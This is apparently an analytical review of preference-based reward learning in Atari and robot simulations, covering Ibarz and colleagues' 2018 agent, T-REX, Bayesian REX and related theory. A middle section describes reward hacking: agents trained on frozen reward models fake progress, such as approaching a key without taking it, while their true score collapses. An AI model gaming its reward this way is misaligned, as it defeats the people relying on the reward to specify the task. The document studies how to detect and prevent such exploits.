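The agent with demonstrations and the shortest schedule outscored the agent with comparisons only and the full schedule. It used 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1, a saving of two-thirds. Ibarz and colleagues highlight this result, but the agent with comparisons only did better with 3,400 labels than with the full schedule, scoring 7,800. Compared with that run, demonstrations saved at most a little over a third of the human time. The saving disappears at higher scores. The older actor-critic agent reached 13,000 with 7.3 hours of labelling, while the agent with demonstrations reached 14,000 with 10.5 hours of human work.

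The result also depends on how fast people label. A rate of 750 an hour means 4.8 seconds per label, and Christiano and colleagues' annotators took three to five. At three seconds, the 2.9 hours fall to 2.3 and the 9.1 hours to 5.7, still a saving of more than half. But the run with 3,400 labels would then take 2.8 hours, so the saving over that run would be only about half an hour.

The claimed halving fits the other games less well. No ratio can be calculated for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent never started making progress with any number of comparisons alone that the team tried. Demonstrations added 20 minutes of human work in Pong, where the score stayed the same, and 47 minutes in Enduro, where it was lower. In BeamRider, the agent scored 4,000 points with 3,400 labels and no demonstrations, which took 4.5 hours of work. It scored 4,100 with the full schedule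 of demonstrations and automatic labels, which took 9.8 hours.

The claim may rest on the results for all nine games together. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 labels, the agent scored higher on its worst game than the agent with comparisons only and 6,800 labels did on its median game. The human time was about 5.2 hours for the first and 9.1 for the second. But this compares different games, so it does not measure the time saved on either. The scores are also scaled from 0 for random play to 1 for the best agent in the experiment, so an agent can score close to 1 in Seaquest with about 1,000 points, even though the tester averaged 74,374.

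Demonstrations were essential in two games, probably saved time in Q\*bert and added time in others. The "typically halves" figure averages over these cases, so it is a poor guide to a new game. A better guide is whether the agent can reach any reward by itself. If it can't, even one recorded game is likely to be worth the effort.

### How many games the agent won

The paper gives different counts of the games in which its method beats imitation. The abstract gives seven. The results section gives eight, every game except Private Eye, and in six games the method wins in every condition. The discussion section links the figure of seven to runs with about 1,000 comparisons, which must mean the shortest schedule. The eight wins are for demonstrations and comparisons without automatic labels. With automatic labels and the full schedule, the agent outscored Hester and colleagues' clones in all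 nine games, including Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues also claim superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro. "Superhuman" here means better than one game tester, who lost at Pong on average. By the same standard, Breakout should count as a third game, since the agent averaged 85 points and the tester's best game was 79. They may have left it out from caution. Breakout had some of the noisiest results in the experiment because the score depends heavily on whether the agent happens to discover tunnelling in a given run, so a six-point lead averaged over three runs could be luck. The lead over the tester's average of 38 is much less likely to be.

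Agents with a learned reward beat the demonstrator in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, but the agent trained only on comparisons did at least as well as the one that also had demonstrations, scoring 19 points in Pong, 1,600 in Enduro and 100 in Breakout. Demonstrations did help in four other games, but there the agent with a learned reward stayed well below the demonstrator, reaching 72% of the demonstrator's average score in Private Eye, 49% in Hero, 16% in Q\*bert and 9% in Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment shows no game in which demonstrations helped an agent beat the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues later compared these scores with those of T-REX, a method that learns its reward from ranked demonstrations.

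The results on Hero suggest that the learned reward often held the agent back. With the same recordings and the true reward, Hester and colleagues' agent averaged 106,000 points, more than the tester scored in their best game. With the learned reward, the agent scored about as much as the tester did in their worst game. The agent with the true reward also trained for longer, which may explain some of this threefold gap but probably not all of it.

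### Human annotators and synthetic labels

The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to synthetic labels was also concerned that human labels nearly always gave worse results. The difference was small in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. Each schedule with human labels was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

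Some of the gap comes from labeling mistakes. The annotators' error rate was 5% to 10%, which means 340 to 680 wrong labels on a full schedule. The team tested the effect by adding errors to synthetic labels at different rates. At the annotators' error rate, performance hardly dropped in most games but got significantly worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Most pairs of clips in that game are ties, so the reward model relies on few informative labels, and a few wrong ones can probably outweigh them.

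The rest of the gap comes from annotators who wanted something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying. Exploring a room full of traps involves dying often, so the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball. A clip lasts 1.7 seconds, so an annotator can usually see a hit but often not the resulting point. The agent then found that letting the ball drop sometimes earned more learned reward, because the restart offered an easy hit.

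Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage it. Such encouragement had helped Christiano and colleagues' agent in Enduro, but in the 2018 experiments it more often created what the team calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeats a rewarded but fruitless action indefinitely. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably, because a recording shows the whole route to a reward, not just a promising step towards it.

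Some differences between human and synthetic labels did no harm. In Q\*bert, annotators didn't notice whether the agent had covered one tile or two, so the reward model trained on their labels was imprecise on single clips. Over 1,000 decisions these errors evened out, and the model's total reward tracked the game score well.

### What happened when labelling stopped

The reward models trained on synthetic labels were good by the usual measures. Even a perfect model has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every tie, so the share of ties sets a minimum for the average loss. The models for BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came close to this minimum. The Enduro model's loss was more than four times the minimum, mainly because Enduro awards points continuously for speed and the synthetic labels rank one clip higher even when the two differ by one point. The model did not capture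 those tiny differences, but it learned what mattered, such as avoiding crashes. In most games the modelled reward followed the true score closely, especially over long stretches of play.

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though having a finished reward from the start should have made the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it hacked the reward model, and its modelled reward kept rising while its true score collapsed.

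*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, describes the agents' behavior. In Hero, the agent fired shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it looked as if it would pick up the key but didn't, and in Private Eye, it made moves that seemed to lead to catching a suspect.

All three faults involve reward that arrives slightly too early. When a clip ends with the agent taking the key, the label credits the whole clip, so the model learns to reward the last moments of the approach as well. This is harmless in ordinary play, because the agent then takes the key and the total reward comes out about right. But the agent can take the key only once, and if it keeps approaching and missing, the key stays in place and it collects the early reward each time. A reward model can therefore predict the score accurately on the play it was trained on and still give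 the highest total reward to useless behavior.

Continued labelling closes the loophole because the agent soon spends most of its play on the exploit, and the clips for labelling come from that play. If one clip shows the agent missing the key and the other shows it scoring, the annotator prefers the second, and training lowers the predicted reward for the miss. If neither clip contains any points, the annotator marks a tie, and training brings the clips' total predicted rewards closer together, which also lowers the inflated total. The predicted reward for past misses in the replay buffer falls too.

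Catching an exploit takes only a few labels. On the full schedule, the annotator labels about 50 pairs of clips per 100,000 decisions at the start of a run and about five at the end. Even at the end, an exploit that takes up a tenth of the agent's play will appear in about one of the ten clips labelled per 100,000 decisions, or about ten clips per million decisions. When labelling continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the modelled reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but they found no lasting reward hacking.

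The annotator therefore can't give all the feedback in advance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, since keeping people available at the right moments could otherwise be too expensive. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, look for loopholes more directly. They start with a human-written reward function, train an agent on it, and ask for comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. An exploit then appears in the comparisons as soon as the agent adopts it. When a label contradicts the written reward, their training favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one. In tests with synthetic labels, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons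 than learning a reward from scratch.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the frozen-model test, to which Ibarz and colleagues gave only half a page. Using a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better agent's clips showed almost nothing but good running, so the model never learned to give useful rewards to an untrained agent. They did not see the same effect in their small grid-like environments, and they caution that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

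If their explanation holds for Atari, demonstrations may make the reward model less reliable for any agent that starts without them, because an agent that starts by copying an expert produces fewer clips of bad play. The frozen models failed in the three games that the team had added because they are so hard without demonstrations. This is only suggestive, because rewards are also rare in these games, which makes the timing errors easier to exploit.

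McKinney and colleagues argue more generally that if a reward model works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has used preferences to learn a policy rather than a reward function, with the reward model serving as a useful training aid. This matters little to someone who wants one good Hero player, since they can keep the agent and discard the reward model, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to reuse the reward with a stronger learner.

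## T-REX, a reward learned from ranked demonstrations

The 2018 agent used demonstrations to reach parts of a game it could not find by itself, but in the games where this helped, it never matched the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues' method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), takes a small set of poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and trains a reward model to reproduce the ranking. The agent then learns from scratch by maximising the modelled reward, without imitating the demonstrations. If the reward model has learned what makes the better demonstrations better, it may also correctly score behaviour that is better than all of them. Without this reward extrapolation, an agent has little chance of outperforming its demonstrator.

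### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX needs only a recording of what appeared on the screen, so a video without the player's actions is enough. If τᵢ ≺ τⱼ means that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, training adjusts the reward model $\hat r$ so that, as far as possible,

$$\sum_{o \in \tau_i} \hat r(o) < \sum_{o \in \tau_j} \hat r(o) \quad \text{whenever } \tau_i \prec \tau_j.$$

T-REX uses the same Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss as the earlier systems, but the ranking is complete before the agent starts to play, and there is no feedback after that. Fitting the reward model doesn't involve playing the game, whereas some IRL methods have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

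Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations for each Atari game, which form only 66 pairs, far too few for a network that learns from pixels. T-REX therefore compares snippets. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes a snippet of the same length from each, and labels the one from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. For most Atari games it created 6,000 pairs, with snippets of 50 to 100 observations, or about three to seven seconds of play. Many of the labels are wrong, because a good game of Breakout contains some misses and a bad one contains some good rallies. The automatic labels in the 2018 work had the same fault. T-REX relies on the errors averaging out over thousands of pairs.

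Cutting the games into snippets adds no human judgment. There are about 479 million ways to order 12 games, so a complete ranking carries at most 29 bits of information. Everything else the reward model learns has to come from the recordings and from how the program pairs the snippets.

### What the pairing rule assumes

On Atari, Brown and colleagues got better results when they restricted which snippets could be paired. The program picks a random starting point for the snippet from the worse game, and the snippet from the better game must start at least as far into its own game. Without this rule, the program could pair an early snippet from the better game of Breakout, showing a full wall of bricks, with a later snippet from the worse game, where the wall already has gaps. It would then label the full wall as better just because it came from the better game.

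The rule builds in the assumption that later screens are worth more than earlier ones. Brown and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it encourages a reward that rises as the player makes progress. But since the better snippet never starts earlier than the worse one, a reward model that gave higher rewards to later screens would agree with almost every label without needing to learn anything from the ranking. Rewarding later screens does little harm in Breakout, where later screens show fewer bricks and the aim is to break bricks. It works less well in a game where a player can survive for a long time without making progress.

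### Simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. The demonstrator was a program that the team trained on the true reward and saved at regular intervals. They recorded one run of 1,000 steps from each saved version and gave T-REX only the worst runs, ranked by their true return.

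The agent's reward was the average output of five reward models plus the simulator's standard penalty for forceful movements. The penalty is written by hand, but an agent trained on it alone did not learn to move forward.

The table shows how far the robots travelled. T-REX's results are averages over five training runs. The imitation column gives the better result from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO). BCO estimates the demonstrator's actions from successive observations and then copies them.

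| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by time | Imitation | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
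| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every test on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It learned a reward from nine Hopper demonstrations, none of which got further than 3.7, and an agent trained on that reward got almost as far as one trained on the true reward.

In the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations the robot crawls, and the agent that learned from them crawled faster. Only the agent that had seen 24 demonstrations, including some of more upright running, developed a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal, and it covered 72% of the distance achieved by training on the true reward. The learned reward seems to have led each agent to continue the improvement already present in its demonstrations, but not to discover a different way of moving.

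T-REX failed on Ant. With 12 demonstrations that barely moved, the agent did slightly better than the best of them but still covered less than 3% of the possible distance. With 40 demonstrations, the best of which reached 54.6, it travelled only 7.3, much less than the BCO clone. Brown and colleagues compared the modelled return with the true return on runs the reward model had not seen, including much better ones, and found a weaker correlation for Ant than for the other two robots. More and better demonstrations therefore do not guarantee a better reward. On Hopper, too, 12 demonstrations gave a worse result than nine.

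### Eight Atari games

For Atari, the demonstrations again came from partly trained programs, and the true score again determined the ranking. The reward model's input omitted the score, the number of lives and other clues, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the car's race position in Enduro, because the network might otherwise have learned to rely on these displays instead of the play. The agent then trained on the modelled reward for 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method like the one Christiano and colleagues used.

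The program converts each reward to a value between 0 and 1 before passing it to PPO, so the agent never loses reward and earns a little more for every decision it survives. In many Atari games, staying alive is a large part of playing well, so this could raise the score even if the reward model had learned nothing useful. The same laboratory tested this possibility in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) by training agents on a constant reward of 1 per decision.

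| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

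T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays, taken from the best of three training runs. Someone who needs a learned reward has no true score to pick the best run by, so they should expect a lower result. The narrow wins in Pong and Seaquest might disappear if the scores were averaged over all three runs.

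The constant reward also beat the best of T-REX's demonstrations in five of those seven games, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In BeamRider it also beat T-REX. In these five games, outperforming the demonstrator is therefore not enough to show that the reward model learned anything from the ranking. The learned reward did clearly better than the constant reward in Space Invaders and in Breakout, where it more than tripled the score. It was essential in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing.

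Brown and colleagues also checked the reward models by comparing predicted and true returns on play much better than the demonstrations. The returns matched well in BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, which no demonstration had achieved. In Enduro, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed the player's car passing another, and the one with the lowest showed it falling behind. These examples are good evidence that a reward model can extrapolate.

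The match was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the reward model gave the most reward to long games without a big win or loss, and the agent lost by two points on average. In Hero, the agent scored zero, while even the BCO clone scored 2,167. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. Limited exploration probably contributed too. The 2018 agent needed demonstrations to find its way around Hero, but T-REX uses them only to learn a reward, so its agent has to explore without help.

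*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reuses the 12 demonstrations for the five games in which T-REX had extrapolated well. Its method, Bayesian REX, samples many thousands of reward functions according to how well they fit the ranking, whereas T-REX keeps only the reward model that fits best. Agents trained on the average of the sampled functions beat the best demonstration in all five games, so the gains do not depend on a particular training procedure. But in Enduro, training on the average reward gave a score of 488, while training on the single most probable reward gave only 135. Both rewards were inferred from the same 66 comparisons, which evidently leave much of the reward undetermined.

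### The Q\*bert trick

T-REX's largest gain was in Q\*bert, where the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though the reward model extrapolated poorly. Brown and colleagues found that the agent had learned a repeatable way to make Coily, the enemy that chases the player around the pyramid, jump off the edge, which earns points each time. None of the demonstrations showed this behaviour.

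Agents trained on the true score have found a similar trick. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and combines the versions that score best. One of their Q\*bert agents collected some points, then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

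The trick raises the true score, so it is not reward hacking in the usual sense. But it is little evidence that the reward model learned how Q\*bert works. If a cycle like this keeps the game going, any reward that is always positive will encourage it, and the agent with the constant reward also scored 17,074. Q\*bert is therefore best left out of a count of games in which an agent trained on a learned reward outscored its demonstrator.

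### Human players and imperfect rankings

Brown and colleagues also tried demonstrations by people. From the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, a collection of recorded human play, they took 12 games by novices for each of five titles and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best human game in three of the five:

| Game | Average novice game | Best novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
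| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

T-REX's results with human demonstrations resemble those with demonstrations by programs. It did well in the shooting and pinball games and failed in the two games that, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims. The type of game seems to matter more than whether a person or a program provides the demonstrations.

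All these rankings came from the true score. To test human rankings, the team showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of the original demonstrations side by side, with a short description of the goal, and asked which was better. They collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs that ended in a tie or in "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66. The main text gives the labels' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but the appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro, so the range should start at 58.6%.

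With these labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games: BeamRider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Its score fell from 587 to almost zero in Enduro and from −2 to −13 in Pong, and it still scored close to zero in Hero.

Oddly, the accuracy of the labels mattered little in some games. The BeamRider labels were wrong for 37% of pairs, yet the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. In Q\*bert, where 24% were wrong, it scored 66,082, twice as much as with the true ranking.

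The pairing rule may explain part of this. Even if the workers prefer the worse of two games, the program takes a snippet from that game that starts no earlier than the snippet from the other. The label is wrong about which game is better, but the reward model still learns from it that later screens are worth more. The squashed rewards also encourage survival whatever the ranking. Neither effect helped in Enduro. Short snippets had not worked there, so the team trained its reward model on whole games, sped up by skipping frames, and survival alone earns no points. The reward model therefore had only the ranking to learn from. But Enduro also had the least accurate labels, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

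Brown and colleagues varied the number of ranking errors more systematically on Hopper. They took nine ranked demonstrations, which form 36 pairs, and repeatedly swapped neighbours in the ranking. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs (about five) were in the wrong order. A few such swaps mostly misorder runs of similar quality, so a judge who sometimes mistakes a very bad run for a very good one could harm performance more.

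In a last test, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations without a judge, by when the learning program had produced them, assuming that later runs are better. In most of the robot tests shown earlier, this worked about as well as the true ranking. They write that the agents with time-based rankings outperformed both imitation methods in every case except Ant with 40 demonstrations. Their figures show another exception on Hopper with 18 demonstrations, where the GAIL agent travelled 12.6 and the T-REX agent 11.2.

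Ranking demonstrations by time requires no labels, but it does require recordings of a steadily improving learner. In this test, the learner improved because it was training on the true reward. A person practising a new skill could provide similar recordings without that reward, though their progress would probably be less steady.

### Counting comparisons against the 2018 agent

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games with at most 66 comparisons per game. Brown and colleagues contrast this with the 2018 agent of Ibarz and colleagues, which they report beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games and needed 3,400 comparisons.

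The figure of 3,400 is too low, because the scores they quote for the 2018 agent come from runs on the full schedule, which had 6,800 labels as well as the automatic ones. The figure of 66 is higher than necessary, because some comparisons follow from others. If game A is better than B and B is better than C, nobody has to compare A with C. If the pairs are well chosen and every answer is right, 30 comparisons are always enough to sort 12 items. T-REX therefore needed between one hundredth and one two-hundredth as many labels as the 2018 agent, by a simple count.

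Each T-REX label takes longer to make, however. A 2018 annotator judged two 1.7-second clips, while a T-REX judge compares two whole games. In the Bayesian REX experiments, a partly trained BeamRider agent that scored about as much as the average demonstration played for around 1,400 decisions, or about a minute and a half. At that length, watching 66 pairs side by side would take about 1.7 hours, enough time for roughly 1,300 of the short labels. Six judgments per pair, as on Mechanical Turk, would take more than ten hours, longer than the nine hours needed for the full 2018 schedule. One careful judge who sorted the games with 30 comparisons would need about 47 minutes. T-REX can therefore save a lot of human time, but much less than one would expect from the number of labels, and perhaps none if the judges are unreliable.

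The count of games won is even less comparable, because the two agents had to beat very different demonstrators. Brown and colleagues report that the 2018 demonstrations were on average 38 times better than theirs. The gap varies widely by game. The best 2018 demonstration scored about two and a half times as much as the best T-REX demonstration in Breakout, but almost 170 times as much in Seaquest.

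Seven games appear in both experiments, so the two agents can be held to the same standard:

| Standard, over the seven shared games | T-REX | 2018 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the best of T-REX's demonstrations | 6 | 6 |
| Beats the best of the 2018 demonstrations | 1 | 3 |

T-REX scores below its own demonstrations only in Hero, and the 2018 agent scores below those same demonstrations only in Seaquest. T-REX beats the expert tester's best score only in Breakout, while the 2018 agent beats it in Breakout, Pong and Enduro. A weaker demonstrator therefore explains much of T-REX's better record against its own demonstrator. Each agent learned from its own demonstrations, so the table does not show how either would have done with the other's.

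T-REX scored higher than the 2018 agent in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and lower in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Brown and colleagues mention only Q\*bert and Seaquest as wins, although their table has T-REX ahead in Breakout by 221 to 85. T-REX had the advantage of being scored on the best of three runs, while the 2018 scores are averages of three, but the 2018 agent had the advantage of playing four times as many frames.

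The 2018 agent that had 6,800 labels and no demonstrations provides a better test of whether ranked demonstrations can replace comparisons. T-REX outscored that agent in BeamRider, Breakout and Q\*bert and did worse in Enduro, Pong and Seaquest. However, the constant reward, which used no labels, also outscored the 2018 agent in BeamRider and Q\*bert. Breakout is therefore the only game in which a ranking of 12 poor demonstrations clearly replaced several thousand comparisons. Even there, the ranking may not explain all of T-REX's advantage, because the reinforcement learning algorithms also differed.

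T-REX saves labels partly by never collecting more, so its reward stays fixed. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises this because the agent can run into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The 2018 experiments with frozen reward models had already shown that a fixed reward can fail badly in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and T-REX scored zero in both. T-REX does have one advantage over those frozen models, because its demonstrations include plenty of bad play, which gives the reward model some basis for judging an agent that is just starting to learn.

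A few extra labels may be enough to correct a mistake once someone notices it. In Breakout, Bayesian REX at first predicted a higher return for an agent that never released the ball than for four agents that played. The researchers then added two games to the ranking, one by the idle agent and one by a well-trained agent. The idle agent's predicted return fell from 41 to −5, below all the others'.

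## Formal conditions for beating the demonstrator

T-REX outscored its best demonstration in most tests but had no guarantee of doing so. Later in 2019, three of its four developers, Brown, Goo and Niekum, published *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. The paper gives a condition under which an agent is certain to beat its demonstrator and analyses how comparisons narrow down the reward.

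### Feature counts

The theory assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number that describes the screen, such as 1 if a brick has just broken and 0 otherwise. If φ(o) lists the features of screen o and w lists their weights, the reward is

$$\hat r(o) = w^\top \phi(o).$$

A neural network fits this form if its last layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The theory treats those outputs as given, but T-REX has to learn them along with the weights.

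A policy's feature counts, written $\Phi_\pi$, are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Suppose a Breakout policy breaks one brick immediately and another after 100 decisions, and loses the ball after 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, its count of broken bricks is 1 + 0.37 = 1.37, and its count of lost balls is 0.13. If a brick has a weight of 0.5 and a lost ball −0.5, the return is 0.5 × 1.37 − 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.62. In general, the return is $w^\top \Phi_\pi$, so two policies with the same feature counts earn the same return whatever the weights.

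### How accurate the learned reward has to be

Let e be the largest error in the learned reward on any screen, and let $\epsilon_\Phi$ be the largest gap in any single feature count between the agent and an optimal policy π\*. If the absolute weights add up to at most 1, Theorem 1 guarantees that the agent's expected true return exceeds the average return of the demonstrations D when

$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

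The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum. The right side is the agent's largest possible shortfall, which has two parts because the true reward equals the learned reward plus an error. The difference in feature counts, multiplied by the weights, contributes at most $\epsilon_\Phi$. The error can contribute up to 2e per decision, if the learned reward undervalues every screen on the optimal route by e and overvalues every screen on the agent's route by e. The discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the second term is 2e/(1 − γ).

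With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier on e is 200. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. With the feature term set to zero, the demonstrator has to fall short by more than 2 points when e is 0.01 and by more than 20 when e is 0.1. When e is 0.5, the shortfall would have to exceed 100, which is impossible. Equivalently, the largest error in the reward has to be less than half the demonstrator's average loss per decision.

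A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, which fits T-REX's good record against weak demonstrations. The theorem uses the demonstrations' average return. The same proof works with the best demonstration's return, but this raises the required accuracy. The agent may also have a different body or different actions from the demonstrator, as long as the same features describe both.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A reward model that outputs exactly half the true reward leads to the same best policy, but if the largest true reward is 1, e is 0.5 and the guarantee disappears. Comparisons do not determine the reward's scale or zero point, so someone would have to choose both well before the theorem could apply. The feature term can also be large even when the agent is optimal. Suppose tunnelling on the left or right of the Breakout wall yields the same return, and the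 features record where bricks break. An optimal agent that tunnels on the left can then have very different feature counts from an optimal policy that tunnels on the right. A less strict version of the proof replaces $\epsilon_\Phi$ with the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return under the learned reward, which is zero for an agent that fully optimises that reward.

The condition is hard to check because computing e requires the true reward. Since e is a maximum over all screens, including those that no demonstration reached, one badly scored screen is enough to void the guarantee, even if the agent never visits it. Good accuracy on the training data does not help much either, as 2018 experiments with frozen reward models showed in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

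### What a ranking adds to an optimal demonstration

Theorem 1 applies to any learned reward, regardless of how the agent learned it. To explain why rankings should produce a better reward, Brown, Goo and Niekum use an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* by Castro, Li and Zhang (2019). A conference rejected that paper in 2011, and Castro posted it in 2019 after Brown asked how to cite it.

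Suppose an agent chooses once between actions a, b and c, which lead to different outcomes with true rewards of 1, −100 and 0. An optimal demonstrator always takes a. A learned reward of 1 for a and 0 for both others explains this behaviour perfectly, but it gives the disastrous b the same reward as the neutral c. This is harmless while a is available, but if a stops working, the agent has no reason to prefer c to b. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst as a, c, b rules this reward out because c must now score higher than b, although the ranking doesn't show how much worse b is.

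Castro and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room, divided into a 16-by-16 grid, where even rows gave more reward than odd ones. The optimal route did not reveal this difference. They ranked four kinds of behaviour and learned a reward from the ranking. The resulting policies performed at least 20% better than those from an IRL method trained only on the optimal behaviour. However, the paper omits the detailed figures, and their method was given more behaviour as well as a ranking.

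Brown, Goo and Niekum generalise the example by proving that a total ranking of all policies never leaves more candidate rewards than knowing the best policy alone. The proof goes as follows:

1. If policy A is at least as good as policy B, the true weights satisfy $w^\top(\Phi_A - \Phi_B) \ge 0$. Geometrically, a flat plane through the origin divides all possible weights into two halves, and the true weights lie in a known half.
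2. Knowing the best policy gives one such inequality for every other policy.
3. A total ranking gives all of those inequalities, because the best policy ranks above every other, and adds one for each pair of the remaining policies.
4. Extra inequalities can remove candidates but cannot bring any back.

The example with three actions has six possible orders of the outcomes, and by symmetry each order accounts for a sixth of all possible rewards. Knowing that a is best leaves two orders, and knowing the full ranking leaves one. With 12 outcomes that each have a separate reward, knowing the best outcome leaves a twelfth of the possible rewards, while knowing the full ranking leaves about one in 479 million.

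However, this ranking includes the optimal policy, which someone with 12 poor demonstrations doesn't have. If the demonstrator has only tried b and c, ranking c above b leaves three of the six possible orders of a, b and c, and a comes first in only one of them. A ranking of poor behaviour can help identify better behaviour only if the two share features. On HalfCheetah, for example, a reward for forward speed puts the slow demonstrations in the right order and also ranks faster runs above them. The proposition does not show that the reward model will learn the right feature.

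### How many comparisons it takes

A corollary in the same paper estimates how quickly comparisons remove wrong rewards. The first comparison removes half of the candidates, because a plane through the origin halves a ball of weights centred there. If each further comparison removes half of what remains, k random comparisons leave a fraction $1/2^k$. Seven comparisons would then be enough to remove 99% of wrong rewards, and ten would remove 99.9%.

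To get this repeated halving, Brown, Goo and Niekum assume that every wrong reward conflicts with the same number of possible comparisons, and they calculate only expected values. But a reward close to the true one agrees with almost every comparison, so it is hard to rule out. With two features, each reward can be pictured as a direction on a circle. A comparison with a random dividing line rules out a direction 90 degrees from the truth half the time, but a direction 18 degrees away only one time in ten. Averaged over the whole circle, k comparisons leave 1/(k + 1) of the candidates. Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons.

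With many features, the halving holds better at first because almost all directions are nearly at a right angle to the true one. But removing 99% of the directions then reduces the error less. With 64 features, the size of the last hidden layer in the 2018 reward model, even the closest 1% of directions include some 73 degrees from the true one. Theorem 1 requires a limit on how wrong the learned reward is, but the corollary measures how many wrong rewards remain. The paper doesn't connect the two, so it doesn't give a number of comparisons that would guarantee beating the demonstrator.

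The calculation also assumes that every label is correct. With the 5% to 10% error rate of the 2018 annotators, the chance that seven labels are all correct is between 48% and 70%, and a single wrong label rules out the true reward. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model tolerates errors better, because a wrong label makes the true reward less likely without excluding it.

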